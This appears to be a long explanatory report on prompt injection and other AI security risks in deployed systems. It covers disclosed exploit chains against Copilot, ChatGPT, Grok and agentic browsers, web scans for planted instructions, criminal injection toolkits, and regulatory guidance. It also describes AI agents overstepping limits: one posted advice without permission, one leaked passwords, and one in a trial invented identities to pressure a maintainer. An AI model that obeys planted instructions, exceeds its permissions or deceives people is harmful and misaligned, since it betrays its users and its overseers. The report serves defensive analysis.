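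In July, Rein Security disclosed a chain of flaws in a large retailer's shopping assistant, which answers from retrieved web pages. The assistant's chat box had a filter to block questions unrelated to shopping, but the ordinary search box led to the same system and had weaker checks. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* reports Rein's argument that a filter on the model's input and output cannot inspect the tool calls in between. The argument is sound, but Rein did not name the retailer, so outsiders cannot check the case.

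Three more disclosures followed in August:

- Varonis combined malicious links with poisoned memory to make Copilot leak data. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Microsoft fixed this on its servers.
- Researchers redirected ChatGPT Atlas and Claude in Chrome across websites where the user was logged in. Approval requests did not reliably stop the attacks, according to PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval*.
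- Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes encrypted instructions that made xAI's chatbot Grok leak users' conversations. The mathematical proofs about input filters depend on a similar trick, so this case makes them look less remote from ordinary products.

### From private report to repair

Researchers usually send the vendor a working demonstration privately, either directly or through a company that manages vulnerability reports, such as Bugcrowd. The vendor reproduces the attack, fixes the product and may publish an advisory. The researchers then publish their account. After the initial report, the fix took about four months for EchoLeak, seven weeks for ShadowLeak and 81 days for ZombieAgent.

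A repair on the vendor's servers protects every customer at once. But customers can't inspect it, and sometimes even the researchers who found the flaw learn little about the repair. OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak without telling Radware and acknowledged the fix about a month later. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* notes that Radware did not explain how OpenAI had fixed the later flaws. A company that uses ChatGPT therefore can't tell whether these fixes block whole classes of attacks or only the ones demonstrated.

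Researchers sometimes publish a flaw before it is fixed. Manifold did so after Anthropic had released eight versions of its extension without fully fixing the flaw, according to IANS Research's *Unpatched Claude for Chrome Flaw Could Give Attackers Access to Gmail, Calendar* (2026). Adversa AI had reported the Grok flaw in June, and Grok was still leaking data in late August, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026). Publication helps attackers, but it also lets users protect themselves, for example by removing other extensions or turning approval requests back on.

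### How much a case report can prove

The vendors' response is the strongest evidence that these flaws were real. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all confirmed and repaired flaws in their own products, and they had no commercial reason to invent them. These products had many users and professional security teams.

The reports cannot show how common such paths are, because researchers rarely publish failed attempts. Radware, unusually, describes its early failures, but it does not give the number of runs behind its 100% success rate. Even ten successes in ten independent runs would be compatible with a true rate of about 74%.

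The reports also contain little information about criminal use. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used EchoLeak against its customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis* likewise notes that ShadowLeak is not evidence of a campaign against real victims. But the lack of known ShadowLeak victims is weak evidence that there were none, because the stolen data would have left from OpenAI's servers without a trace on the victims' networks.

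Some later accounts report demonstrations as actual thefts. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), a machine-written summary that does not represent the organisation's official views, states that data theft had already occurred, but Radware's report describes only its researchers' own tests.

Many of those who found these vulnerabilities also sell protection against the attacks they publicise. Aim Security used EchoLeak to announce its new research division, Ravia recommends its own guardrails in its report, and Radware invites readers of its reports to try its protection for agents. This commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about their broader claims and the products they recommend. For example, Radware's advisory describes ShadowLeak as impossible to prevent, but also recommends giving an agent separate permissions for reading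 and acting. A company would have prevented the theft if it had let the agent read its email but not access the web.

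## Attacks, accidents and surveys from real deployments

A vendor's fix confirms that a flaw existed, but not that any criminal used it. To find out what happens outside tests, investigators have searched web pages and email for instructions aimed at AI systems, watched criminal forums, collected accounts of accidents and surveyed companies. Searches can find attempted attacks but seldom show whether they worked, and surveys record only what companies noticed and chose to admit.

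### Searching the web for hidden instructions

Common Crawl is a public archive that copies billions of web pages each month. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the archive's October 2025 release, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. They found 27,860 matches, many in tutorials, news articles and code that only discuss the subject. After checking the matches, they kept 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

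Website operators placed 81% of these instructions themselves. Another 18% were in material that sites published for others, such as job adverts, and 2% were in users' comments and posts.

Khodayari and colleagues found 3,312 more instructions through Censys and Shodan, two services that index machines connected to the internet. They sorted all 15,387 by apparent purpose, and some had more than one:

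| Apparent purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Making an AI system produce nonsense or fail | 8,894 |
| Stopping it from reusing text or personal information | 4,093 |
| Making it reveal that it is an AI | 3,096 |
| Redirecting it for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Only 48 of the instructions promoted a job candidate, although hidden lines in CVs are a popular example of the technique. A CV sent straight to an employer would not appear in a web archive.

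The researchers tested 100 of the instructions by asking 13 models to summarise the pages they came from, with each page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was 3.9% when software had reduced the page to plain text, which removes the signs that a passage was hidden, and 0.2% when the model received the server's full response. About a quarter of the full-response runs produced no usable answer, mostly because the input was too long, so the 0.2% rate does not show that the models resisted well. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway.

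Even at the 3.9% rate, one visit to each of the 13 data-theft instructions would produce about 0.5 successes on average. But every additional agent that reads a page gives the attack another chance to succeed. A model that only writes summaries also has access to little data worth stealing, so the test can't show how often an agent with access to a mailbox would leak data.

The count of instructions is a minimum because Common Crawl misses most pages behind a login, and a list of known phrases misses unusual wording and many other languages. A hostile site can also show its instructions only to AI agents and harmless pages to everyone else. A serious attacker has more reason to do this than a site owner who wants to annoy scrapers, so the scan probably underestimates serious attacks the most.

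Google searched the same archive, so its results are not independent evidence. It found candidates by searching for phrases, had its Gemini model classify them and checked the results by hand. It found pranks, self-promotion, requests to stay away and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. It did not see significant numbers of attacks using the more advanced methods researchers had published. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the increase could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

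In March 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described 13 cases from its own monitoring data. One was a scam advert for "military" glasses that contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 believes the advert is the first known attack of its kind but knows of no confirmed success. Another page contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, and a third contained instructions to print the word "cabbage" five million times.

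Unit 42 concludes that attackers are actively using prompt injection, while Google emphasises how unsophisticated the attempts are. Both can be right because Unit 42 rates severity by the action requested, so a crude line telling an AI to delete its database counts as critical even if hardly any agent could carry it out. Data destruction made up 14.2% of Unit 42's detections, but Unit 42 does not report the total number.

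*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by the security company Forcepoint, reports ten more verified hidden instructions on live sites, including attempts at fraud and theft of access keys. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint saw the same wording on several domains and took it as a sign of organised tools. Shared wording is weak evidence of crime, because site owners also copy each other. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their cases, most of them on the owners' own pages.

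### Pages and buttons that promote their owners

Many AI assistants accept links that fill in the user's question, the feature that Varonis exploited in Reprompt. Some companies put such links behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". The filled-in text contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the clerk clicks one of these buttons on an accounting-software company's blog and asks weeks later which software to buy, the assistant may favour that company without indicating why.

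Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free code, marketed as a way to get cited by AI, makes the button easy to add to a website.

Microsoft does not report how many people clicked or how many assistants stored the instruction. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The review is good evidence that companies are trying this, but it is too limited to show how many recommendations they have changed.

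Other pages contain text meant to influence AI systems that retrieve them. Unit 42 found a site impersonating a betting brand, whose footer text presented it as the only official source. Khodayari and colleagues found a similar claim on 540 pages of one website, along with an instruction not to trust any other source. Neither study shows that a chatbot repeated the claims, but both findings are consistent with the attempts that moderators of supplement forums had reported.

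Propagandists may be doing the same with news. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found that only 5% of answers repeated Kremlin disinformation and 8% cited the network. NewsGuard's figure was probably higher partly because some of its prompts were leading questions or requests to write up the false story.

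Alyukov and colleagues suggest that chatbots cite these sites mainly when reliable outlets have published little on a subject. The poisoning experiments support this explanation, because a planted text only has to outrank other passages on the same subject. If the explanation is right, a citation does not prove that the publisher was targeting chatbots.

### Injection tools for sale

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents. The findings come from Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, which examines products advertised on closed criminal forums. The tools generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions, and subscriptions start at about $150 a month.

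The calendar tool disguises its instructions as a meeting agenda. In Proofpoint's example, the invitation appears in the victim's calendar before the victim accepts it, so an assistant that summarises the calendar may read it straight away. Miggo had already disclosed a flaw in Gemini that could also be exploited through an invitation, but criminals could have thought of this method independently.

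Proofpoint describes the tools as experimental and says an AI system might not read the text that one of them hides in a PDF. It has not seen criminals use these methods regularly or on a large scale. It says criminals have little reason to change because deceiving people still works well. Sophos also found that only a few criminals on underground forums use generative AI in their attacks, although more have advertised for AI specialists since January 2026.

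An advert shows that a seller expects to find buyers, and some of what criminals sell each other doesn't work. Proofpoint also sells email security, so it benefits if companies worry about the tools. Still, a subscription would let someone who knows nothing about language models send these emails, and trying thousands of mailboxes would cost little.

### Accidents without an attacker

In March 2026, an engineer at Meta asked a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague used an AI agent to analyse it, and the agent posted an answer without permission. An employee followed the advice and exposed a large amount of company and user data to engineers who were not authorised to see it, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. The exposure lasted more than two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating but told *The Guardian* that nobody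 had mishandled user data.

Restricting the agent's access to the data would not have prevented the exposure, because an employee with valid permissions made the change. Requiring a second person to approve changes to access rights might have prevented it.

*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a different kind of accident, in which a coding assistant leaked live passwords during a routine code review. When it could not find a configuration file, it collected all the variables stored on the computer instead. The assistant also generated an admission that it had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions. The company's logs would be better evidence of what happened, because the admission is itself model output.

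These cases are hard to count. The coding assistant's behaviour could be counted as one incident or ten. Counting only attacks would leave out both accidents, although a thief can use a leaked password whatever caused the leak. A count of all AI-related leaks would include them but reveal little about prompt injection. The cause can also be uncertain, because an agent that leaks passwords after reading a planted instruction may look exactly like one that leaks them by mistake. An investigator can tell them apart only if someone kept the text the agent read.

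Tests can also cause real incidents. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, describes a trial by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Although nobody had told it to deceive anyone, the agent invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, a real person, who refused the code.

Incident databases add their own errors. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), a machine-written entry, puts the number of companies involved at over 50. Microsoft had counted 50 prompts from 31 companies, so the entry overstates the number of companies by more than 60%.

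### Stolen access to models

Thieves who can use someone else's account don't need to mislead the model. An application identifies itself to a model's developer with an API key, a secret code that also determines who is billed. Smith's *AI Token Jacking* describes a Unit 42 case in which criminals ran up nearly $1 million in charges on stolen keys before the victim stopped them. At the prices used earlier for the company's chatbot, $1 million would pay for about 44 million routine questions.

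Limits on the chatbot's users don't prevent this, because the thief bypasses the orchestrator and sends requests directly to the developer. A spending limit on the account with the developer would still cap the loss.

Pillar Security describes a campaign in which thieves looked for poorly protected AI services, checked which ones worked and sold access to them. Sysdig reports that the sellers found the services with automated scans and traded through Telegram and Discord. Some of the exposed servers connect models to a company's files and databases, so a buyer might be able to reach those too.

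Others steal session tokens, the codes that keep a user logged in. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* examines data from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. The data, which someone released on Telegram on 2 August 2026, contained thousands of tokens that were still valid. A thief can use one without a password or a second login check. A thief with the clerk's token for the company's agent could ask for the supplier records, and the permission checks would treat the request as the clerk's.

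Stolen access can also support attacks on other organisations. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combine automated hacking software with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The company Infrawatch counted 10,848 online services running such software (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*).

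The NCSC's statement is about people using AI to attack ordinary systems through weaknesses that the NCSC says are not new. The statement is not evidence that prompt injection has increased, although headlines about "AI-driven attacks" make it easy to confuse prompt injection with these attacks.

The centre's annual figures are also hard to use for this purpose. In the year to August 2026, it received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, and 337 needed its help. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents among large organisations began with phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on public-facing applications or remote services. These categories could include attacks on AI applications without identifying them, because a chatbot on a public website counts as a public-facing application, and using the clerk's stolen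 session token counts as misuse of a valid account.

### What the surveys measured

The World Economic Forum surveyed about 800 executives and security leaders in 92 countries for its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, produced with the consultancy Accenture. In the survey, 87% of respondents identified AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk. Collard, who works for KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, cites this figure in *Beware the poisoned prompt*.

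Respondents judged separately whether each of several risks had increased over the past year. For AI-related vulnerabilities, 87% said yes, and for fraud and phishing, 77% did. The usual wording wrongly suggests that 87% chose AI from a list. AI had the highest share, but the survey did not measure how fast any risk was growing. The category "AI-related vulnerabilities" also covers much more than prompt injection.

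These opinions come from well-informed people and help explain where companies will spend money, but they do not measure how many attacks occurred. Security leaders read vendor reports and news stories, so a well-publicised demonstration such as EchoLeak could raise the figure even if criminals never copied it.

In 2025, Dimensional Research asked 353 IT professionals responsible for security whether their companies' AI agents had taken unintended actions. ITPro reports that 39% said agents had accessed systems without authorisation, 33% that they had accessed inappropriate data and 32% that they had downloaded it. Dimensional Research conducted the survey for SailPoint, which sells software that controls what people and programs can access.

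For a random sample of n people, the margin of error around a share p is roughly:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With p = 0.39 and n = 353, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. But the formula accounts only for random sampling error, and people who have had trouble with agents may be more willing to answer a survey about them.

The 39% is also a share of respondents, not of agents or actions. If each company ran 50 agents, and each agent independently had a 1% chance of entering the wrong system during the year, about 39% of companies (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) would have at least one such event. The survey result is therefore compatible with agents that rarely misbehave. It combines minor mistakes with serious ones, and it doesn't separate attacks from accidents or from overly broad permissions.

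Another widely repeated figure is that auditors found prompt injection in 73% of the live AI applications they assessed. Collard attributes it to OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance, but gives no sample size. If the figure is accurate, it counts applications that an attacker could mislead, including any that had never been attacked. Companies that pay for an audit may also differ from those that don't.

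### Why known attacks may be few

An attack becomes public only if someone notices it, traces it to the AI application and discloses it. If N is the number of successful attacks, then:

$$\text{Known attacks}=N\times P(\text{noticed})\times P(\text{traced}\mid\text{noticed})\times P(\text{disclosed}\mid\text{traced})$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that companies noticed 20% of successful attacks, traced 50% of those and disclosed 10% of the traced ones. The public would then learn of ten attacks out of 1,000. Ten known cases could also result from only 20 attacks, if companies noticed, traced and disclosed half of them. Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities, so the number of published cases is weak evidence of the total.

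Prompt injections are hard to notice because they often look like ordinary use. If an injection makes a clerk's email agent forward a thread, the mail server records the message as the clerk's own, and the clerk may still get the summary they asked for. An injection that makes an assistant recommend the wrong supplier leaves even less trace, because the assistant might have made the same recommendation without the attack.

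Tracing an incident to its cause requires records that many companies may not keep. An ordinary log might show that the agent sent an email at 10:14, but an investigator also needs the retrieved passages, the tool calls and the model's full input at that moment. Companies have a legitimate reason to delete these records, because they contain confidential text that someone could steal. When the vendor runs the agent on its own servers, as in ShadowLeak, the customer may never have had the records.

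Companies often don't have to disclose security incidents involving their AI systems. Many countries require them to report leaks of personal data, but they usually have no duty to tell anyone if planted text makes a chatbot recommend a product. Even when a company reports a leak, it may not mention that an AI agent was involved.

Attacks may also be rare. Proofpoint's explanation is that criminals still earn enough by deceiving people, which fits the NCSC's finding that most incidents began in familiar ways. Developers have made their models more resistant to attack, and many companies have only recently given agents access to valuable data.

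A diverted payment would be easier to notice than stolen data. An unpaid supplier would soon ask for the money, whereas a company still has its data after an attacker copies it and may notice nothing. None of the web scans or forum studies documents a prompt injection that made an agent divert a payment, which is some evidence that such thefts are uncommon. The lack of documented data thefts is weaker evidence that data theft is rare. Even then, a company could record a diverted payment as ordinary invoice fraud if nobody checked what the agent had read.

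## What governments and industry bodies tell deployers to do

A company that deploys a chatbot has to choose its protections without knowing how many attacks to expect. Governments and industry bodies publish advice on which protections to use, nearly all of it voluntary. They largely recommend the same measures, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### What is binding

The European Union's AI Act is the clearest exception to voluntary guidance. Under Article 15, a high-risk AI system must withstand attempts by outsiders to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, so the article would cover an application that ranks CVs but probably not the clerk's chatbot. The attacks it lists include poisoned training data, tampered models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. It does not name prompt injection,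 but the general duty is broad enough to include it. The duty also applies to a company that builds such a system for its own recruiters, and the fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed this to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. EU data protection law already requires appropriate security for any personal data in these systems.

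Japan's guideline is voluntary. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published it on 27 March 2026 after receiving 52 submissions on a draft (*Results of the public comment solicitation*, 2026). The ministry does not intend it to settle who is responsible for a threat, but following it could help a company in court. Japanese law protects a trade secret only if the owner has managed it as a secret. The ministry expects a company to meet that condition if it takes the recommended measures and manages its data properly, even if its AI system leaks the data. Government bodies have separate rules for buying and using generative AI, updated in June 2026. Each ministry's chief AI officer must report likely high-risk projects to an advisory board, according to Digital Watch's *Japan strengthens generative AI procurement guidelines*.

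The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence". The order defines SI as the same systems that the law already calls AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, so the term includes simple customer-service chatbots. Both terms remain in use because agencies do not have to change older regulations, contracts or historical documents, as the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* shows. CAISI, which ran the agent hijacking tests, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

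CAISSI's parent agency, NIST, publishes most of the US guidance and cannot compel private companies to follow it. Several of its documents are unfinished:

- The final attack taxonomy is still AI 100-2, from March 2025. Vassilev and colleagues published a draft successor, SP 2400-102, on 9 November 2026. It concentrates on agents and adds an index of attacks on them, according to an announcement by NIST (2026).
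- NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes a plan to adapt the agency's general catalogue of security controls to five uses of AI, including chatbots, single agents and groups of agents. So far NIST has released a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, which does not cover the clerk's chatbot.
- NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is a preliminary draft that applies the agency's general security framework to AI. The comment period has closed, and NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* gives its status as "Reviewing Comments".

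Mondaq's legal commentary *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs may use NIST's draft profile to judge whether a company's security was reasonable, even though the profile is voluntary.

In January 2025, Britain published a voluntary code of practice with 13 principles for the cyber security of AI. ETSI, a European standards body, turned it into a technical specification and then a European standard, EN 304 223, which is also voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* raises the possibility of certification programmes based on future specifications. In October 2024, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency issued voluntary guidelines organised by the stages of a system's life, along with a companion guide of optional measures.

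Industry bodies publish more technical material. OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance, ranks ten risks for language model applications, with prompt injection first in the 2025 edition. It has a separate list for agents. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that includes countermeasures and real cases. The Center for Internet Security has written guides to language models, agents and the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. Two companies that sell security products co-wrote the guides, according to Zawya's *CIS, Astrix, and Cequence release new AI security companion guides*.

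| Document | Status in December 2026 | Force for a private company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, with application postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Binding for high-risk systems |
| Japan's security guideline | Final, March 2026 | Voluntary |
| NIST attack taxonomy, AI 100-2 | Final, March 2025 | Voluntary |
| Its successor, SP 2400-102 | Draft, comments due 18 December 2026 | Voluntary |
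| NIST control overlays | Concept paper and one outline | Voluntary |
| NIST Cyber SI Profile | Preliminary draft | Voluntary |
| UK code of practice | Final, January 2025 | Voluntary |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | European standard | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
| Singapore's guidelines | Final, October 2024 | Voluntary |
| OWASP lists and MITRE ATLAS | Published, with periodic updates | Voluntary |

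Agreement between these documents is weaker evidence than it looks, because their writers use each other's work. The Japanese ministry quotes OWASP's definitions and, in an annex, recommends OWASP and ATLAS as sources. NIST plans to base its control overlays partly on its own attack taxonomy. If five bodies recommend the same filter, they may all be relying on the same few experiments.

### How Japan divides the work

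The ministry's guideline is the most useful detailed example because it assigns each measure to the developer or the provider and matches it to particular attacks. It marks the main measures against three attacks as follows:

| Measure | Who takes it | Direct prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection | Denial of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
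| Writing the system prompt | Provider | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checking the user's input | Provider | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checking retrieved data | Provider | | Yes | |
| Checking the output | Provider | Yes | Yes | |
| Limiting permissions | Provider | Yes | Yes | |

An empty cell in the table does not mean that a measure is useless. For instance, the annex recommends limiting the length of outputs to defend against denial of service, but the table leaves that cell empty.

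The clerk's chatbot closely resembles the first of the ministry's two worked cases, an internal chatbot that uses RAG. In that case, an employee either types a malicious prompt to extract data or attacks through a file in the document store. The ministry recommends combining training, a restrictive system prompt, checks and permissions, but warns that even the combination cannot remove the risk.

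The second case is a public chatbot that reads web pages. The ministry adds denial of service to its list of likely attacks but does not include permissions among the main measures. This is reasonable as long as the chatbot can read only public information and has no other tools. If the company connected it to customers' orders, permissions would become essential.

The guideline excludes agents, so it does not cover the company's chatbot once it can read and send email. The ministry plans to add to the guideline as the technology changes. Participants in a training programme at Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency have written a handbook that does cover agents, *生成 AI および AI エージェントを安全に活用するための手引書* (2026).

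### Training the model

The ministry asks developers to train models to refuse harmful requests and to give the system prompt priority over other instructions. It points out that attackers word their inputs more cleverly than ordinary users do, so training designed for general safety may not be enough for security.

The experiments support training as one layer of protection. Newer models resist injection much better than older ones, but CAISI's newly designed attacks showed that a good test score doesn't guarantee that a model will resist new attacks.

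A deployer usually cannot train the model, but it can choose one carefully. The ministry recommends reading what the developer discloses about security and, where useful, running tests. Japan's National Institute of Informatics is collecting material for such tests. Players of its online game submitted about 58,000 attacks on language models, and 8,911 of them succeeded. A company could use a collection like this to check whether a new version of its model has become easier to mislead, though it would learn less about attacks that nobody has tried yet.

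In their 2025 taxonomy of AI attacks, Vassilev and colleagues noted a lack of reliable benchmarks for protective measures, according to SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*. They judge a measure partly by how well it withstands unforeseen attacks.

### Writing the system prompt

The ministry's annex suggests that a system prompt should define the model's role, list the rules it must follow and the requests it must refuse, and explain how to respond to a forbidden request or an attempt to change the rules. For a chatbot that queries a database, the sample rules allow the model only to read data from certain tables.

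These instructions are easy to add, but there is little evidence that they work. Telling models not to reveal their system prompts made little difference in Zheng and colleagues' tests, and the ministry reports no measurements of how much its sample rules help. A company can enforce the database rules more reliably by restricting the permissions of the orchestrator's database account.

Keeping secrets out of the system prompt is much better supported, because a model cannot reveal a password it never receives. OWASP gives similar advice and warns against treating the system prompt as a secret or security control. The ministry also prefers storing the password in a key management service rather than in the computer's environment variables, which an intruder could read. An AI application can also expose these variables without an intruder, as the coding assistant that leaked passwords did.

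Under the UK code, developers should keep a record of changes to the prompt, which would help an investigator find out what instructions the model had on the day of an attack.

### Checking inputs, documents and outputs

The ministry recommends checking user input with both a blocklist of forbidden phrases and a guardrail model that assesses the whole message against written criteria. The annex warns that the guardrail model can slow the application down.

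Governments and industry bodies widely recommend these filters. In experiments, the filters stop many crude attacks but often fail against attackers who adapt to them. The ministry gives no target for false alarms, so a company would have to measure the false alarm rate on its own mail before turning the filter on.

For retrieved documents, the annex recommends the same checks, plus labels that separate outside data from the user's request. It also suggests adding a trust level, for example "high" for official government announcements and "low" for anonymous message boards. The model is supposed to treat low-trust text with more caution.

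The evidence for trust labels is particularly thin. A model may ignore them, as the models Ye and colleagues tested sometimes ignored role labels. The labels would be more useful to the orchestrator, which could exclude low-trust passages before they reach the model.

The checks also focus on hidden instructions, so they would miss a false page in the finance folder that only states a wrong procedure. The ministry's other suggestions fit this attack better. It suggests getting information only from reliable sources, restricting who can add files to the document store, and inspecting the store when its contents change. OWASP treats weaknesses in vector stores as a separate risk and recommends checking the sources of documents. Most of the poisoning experiments began with the attacker's documents already in the store, so they do not measure how much these controls help.

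Output checks vary in reliability. The annex suggests rejecting answers that contain personal details such as names and addresses, but a chatbot for the personnel department may need to give those details to authorised staff. A list of forbidden words would also miss a salary extracted through yes-or-no questions. Checks on tool calls are easier to enforce, because ordinary code can reject any setting or value the company has not permitted. OWASP likewise advises developers to treat a model's output as untrusted before another program uses it.

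### Limiting permissions

Almost every government and industry body recommends least privilege. It is the best supported of the measures, partly because a model cannot leak a payroll file that the orchestrator does not retrieve, however clever the attack. Bodea and colleagues found few thorough tests of access control in RAG, so companies know less about its drawbacks and the mistakes people make when setting it up.

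For a document store, the ministry suggests either tagging passages with access rights or giving each group of users its own section of the database. With separate sections, one missing tag is less likely to expose payroll records, but documents that several groups need may have to be copied or shared between sections.

Advice on agents is more recent. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, contains ten voluntary practices. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but note that deployers may also find them useful. They recommend limiting each agent to the information and tools its task requires, using computing environments that are discarded after one task, and restricting communication between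 agents. They also advise that, where possible, agents connect only to sites on an approved list, through a monitored gateway.

The EchoLeak attack bypassed a similar list of approved domains by using a service on one of them, so a company has to check what each approved site can do on an agent's behalf, as well as who owns it.

Other work on agents is still developing. Singapore published a draft addendum on agents in October 2025. In February 2026, CAISSI, then under its old name, launched its Agent Standards Initiative to encourage industry standards, open protocols and research on agents' security and identity. The initiative places no requirements on companies. *NIST Requesting Industry Input on Security Risks, Safeguards for Agentic AI* (Collins, 2026) reported that NIST also asked the public for evidence on agent security in January.

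Many bodies also recommend human approval. The ministry considers it somewhat effective to show a confirmation box before a browser contacts an outside server, and OWASP recommends approval for high-risk actions. NIST's draft profile emphasises human oversight of AI-assisted actions, according to a summary in the National Law Review. However, few testers in Anthropic's experiment rejected a clearly dangerous command, a strong reason not to make approval the only control.

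CaMeL tracks where each value came from, but none of the ministry's measures do. A company that gives its agent access to email therefore cannot get protection equivalent to CaMeL's by following the chatbot guideline alone.

### Limiting use

The ministry recommends rate limits and limits on the length of inputs and outputs as basic security measures. A footnote in the annex also suggests limiting the number of turns in a conversation, because an attacker may keep changing a question slightly until the model gives a forbidden answer. An attacker can get around the turn limit by starting a new conversation, and can get around a rate limit on a public website by opening more accounts. OWASP includes excessive consumption in its top ten risks. The UK code recommends controls on API access, such as rate limits.

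Combining length and frequency limits greatly reduces what an attack can cost, but the ministry's guideline doesn't recommend specific numbers. Each company has to set its own limits based on how long legitimate questions are and how often staff ask them.

The ministry also lists training and the system prompt as measures against denial of service. There is little evidence for this, since the guideline reports no test of how reliably a model refuses requests that need heavy computation. The model also has to process a long input before it can refuse it, so even a refusal uses some computation. A length limit in the orchestrator rejects the request before it reaches the model.

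### Keeping records

The ministry recommends that companies keep audit logs so they can trace what happened. It adds that the application's purpose may affect whether a company can keep the logs and who may read them. It doesn't specify which parts of the model's input to record.

The UK code is slightly more specific and covers both system and user actions. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and organisations that use these systems must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. That might be too short for an attack through an agent's memory, which could go unnoticed for longer.

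A basic log may record what an agent did but not why. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a NIST workshop in May 2026 where more than 400 participants discussed this problem. Ordinary monitoring of networks, computers and user accounts may miss prompt injection, and incidents can be hard to reproduce because a model's output varies. Participants recommended collecting more information about how an AI system reaches and carries out its decisions. Retrieved passages and tool calls are better starting points than the model's own account of its reasoning, because the orchestrator can record them directly.

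MeriTalk reports that workshop participants saw a conflict between saving prompts, outputs and tool calls for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. NIST plans to consider AI in its log-management guidance, SP 800-92, but has not set a deadline. Until then, a company could store the full records separately, give only a few investigators access and delete the records after a fixed period. That period is hard to choose because nobody has good data on how long attacks usually go unnoticed.

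### Responding to incidents

The October 2026 practices introduce the term "SI control incident" for cases where an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The agencies treat an action as instructed if either the operator or an attacker directed it. According to a footnote, actions caused by prompt injection therefore do not count as the primary cause of a control incident.

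The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the new definition of a control incident depends on whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. Suppose the company's agent forwards a confidential thread. If it was following an instruction in a supplier's email, the definition does not apply. If nobody told it to send the thread and it ignored a restriction on doing so, the company may have had a control incident.

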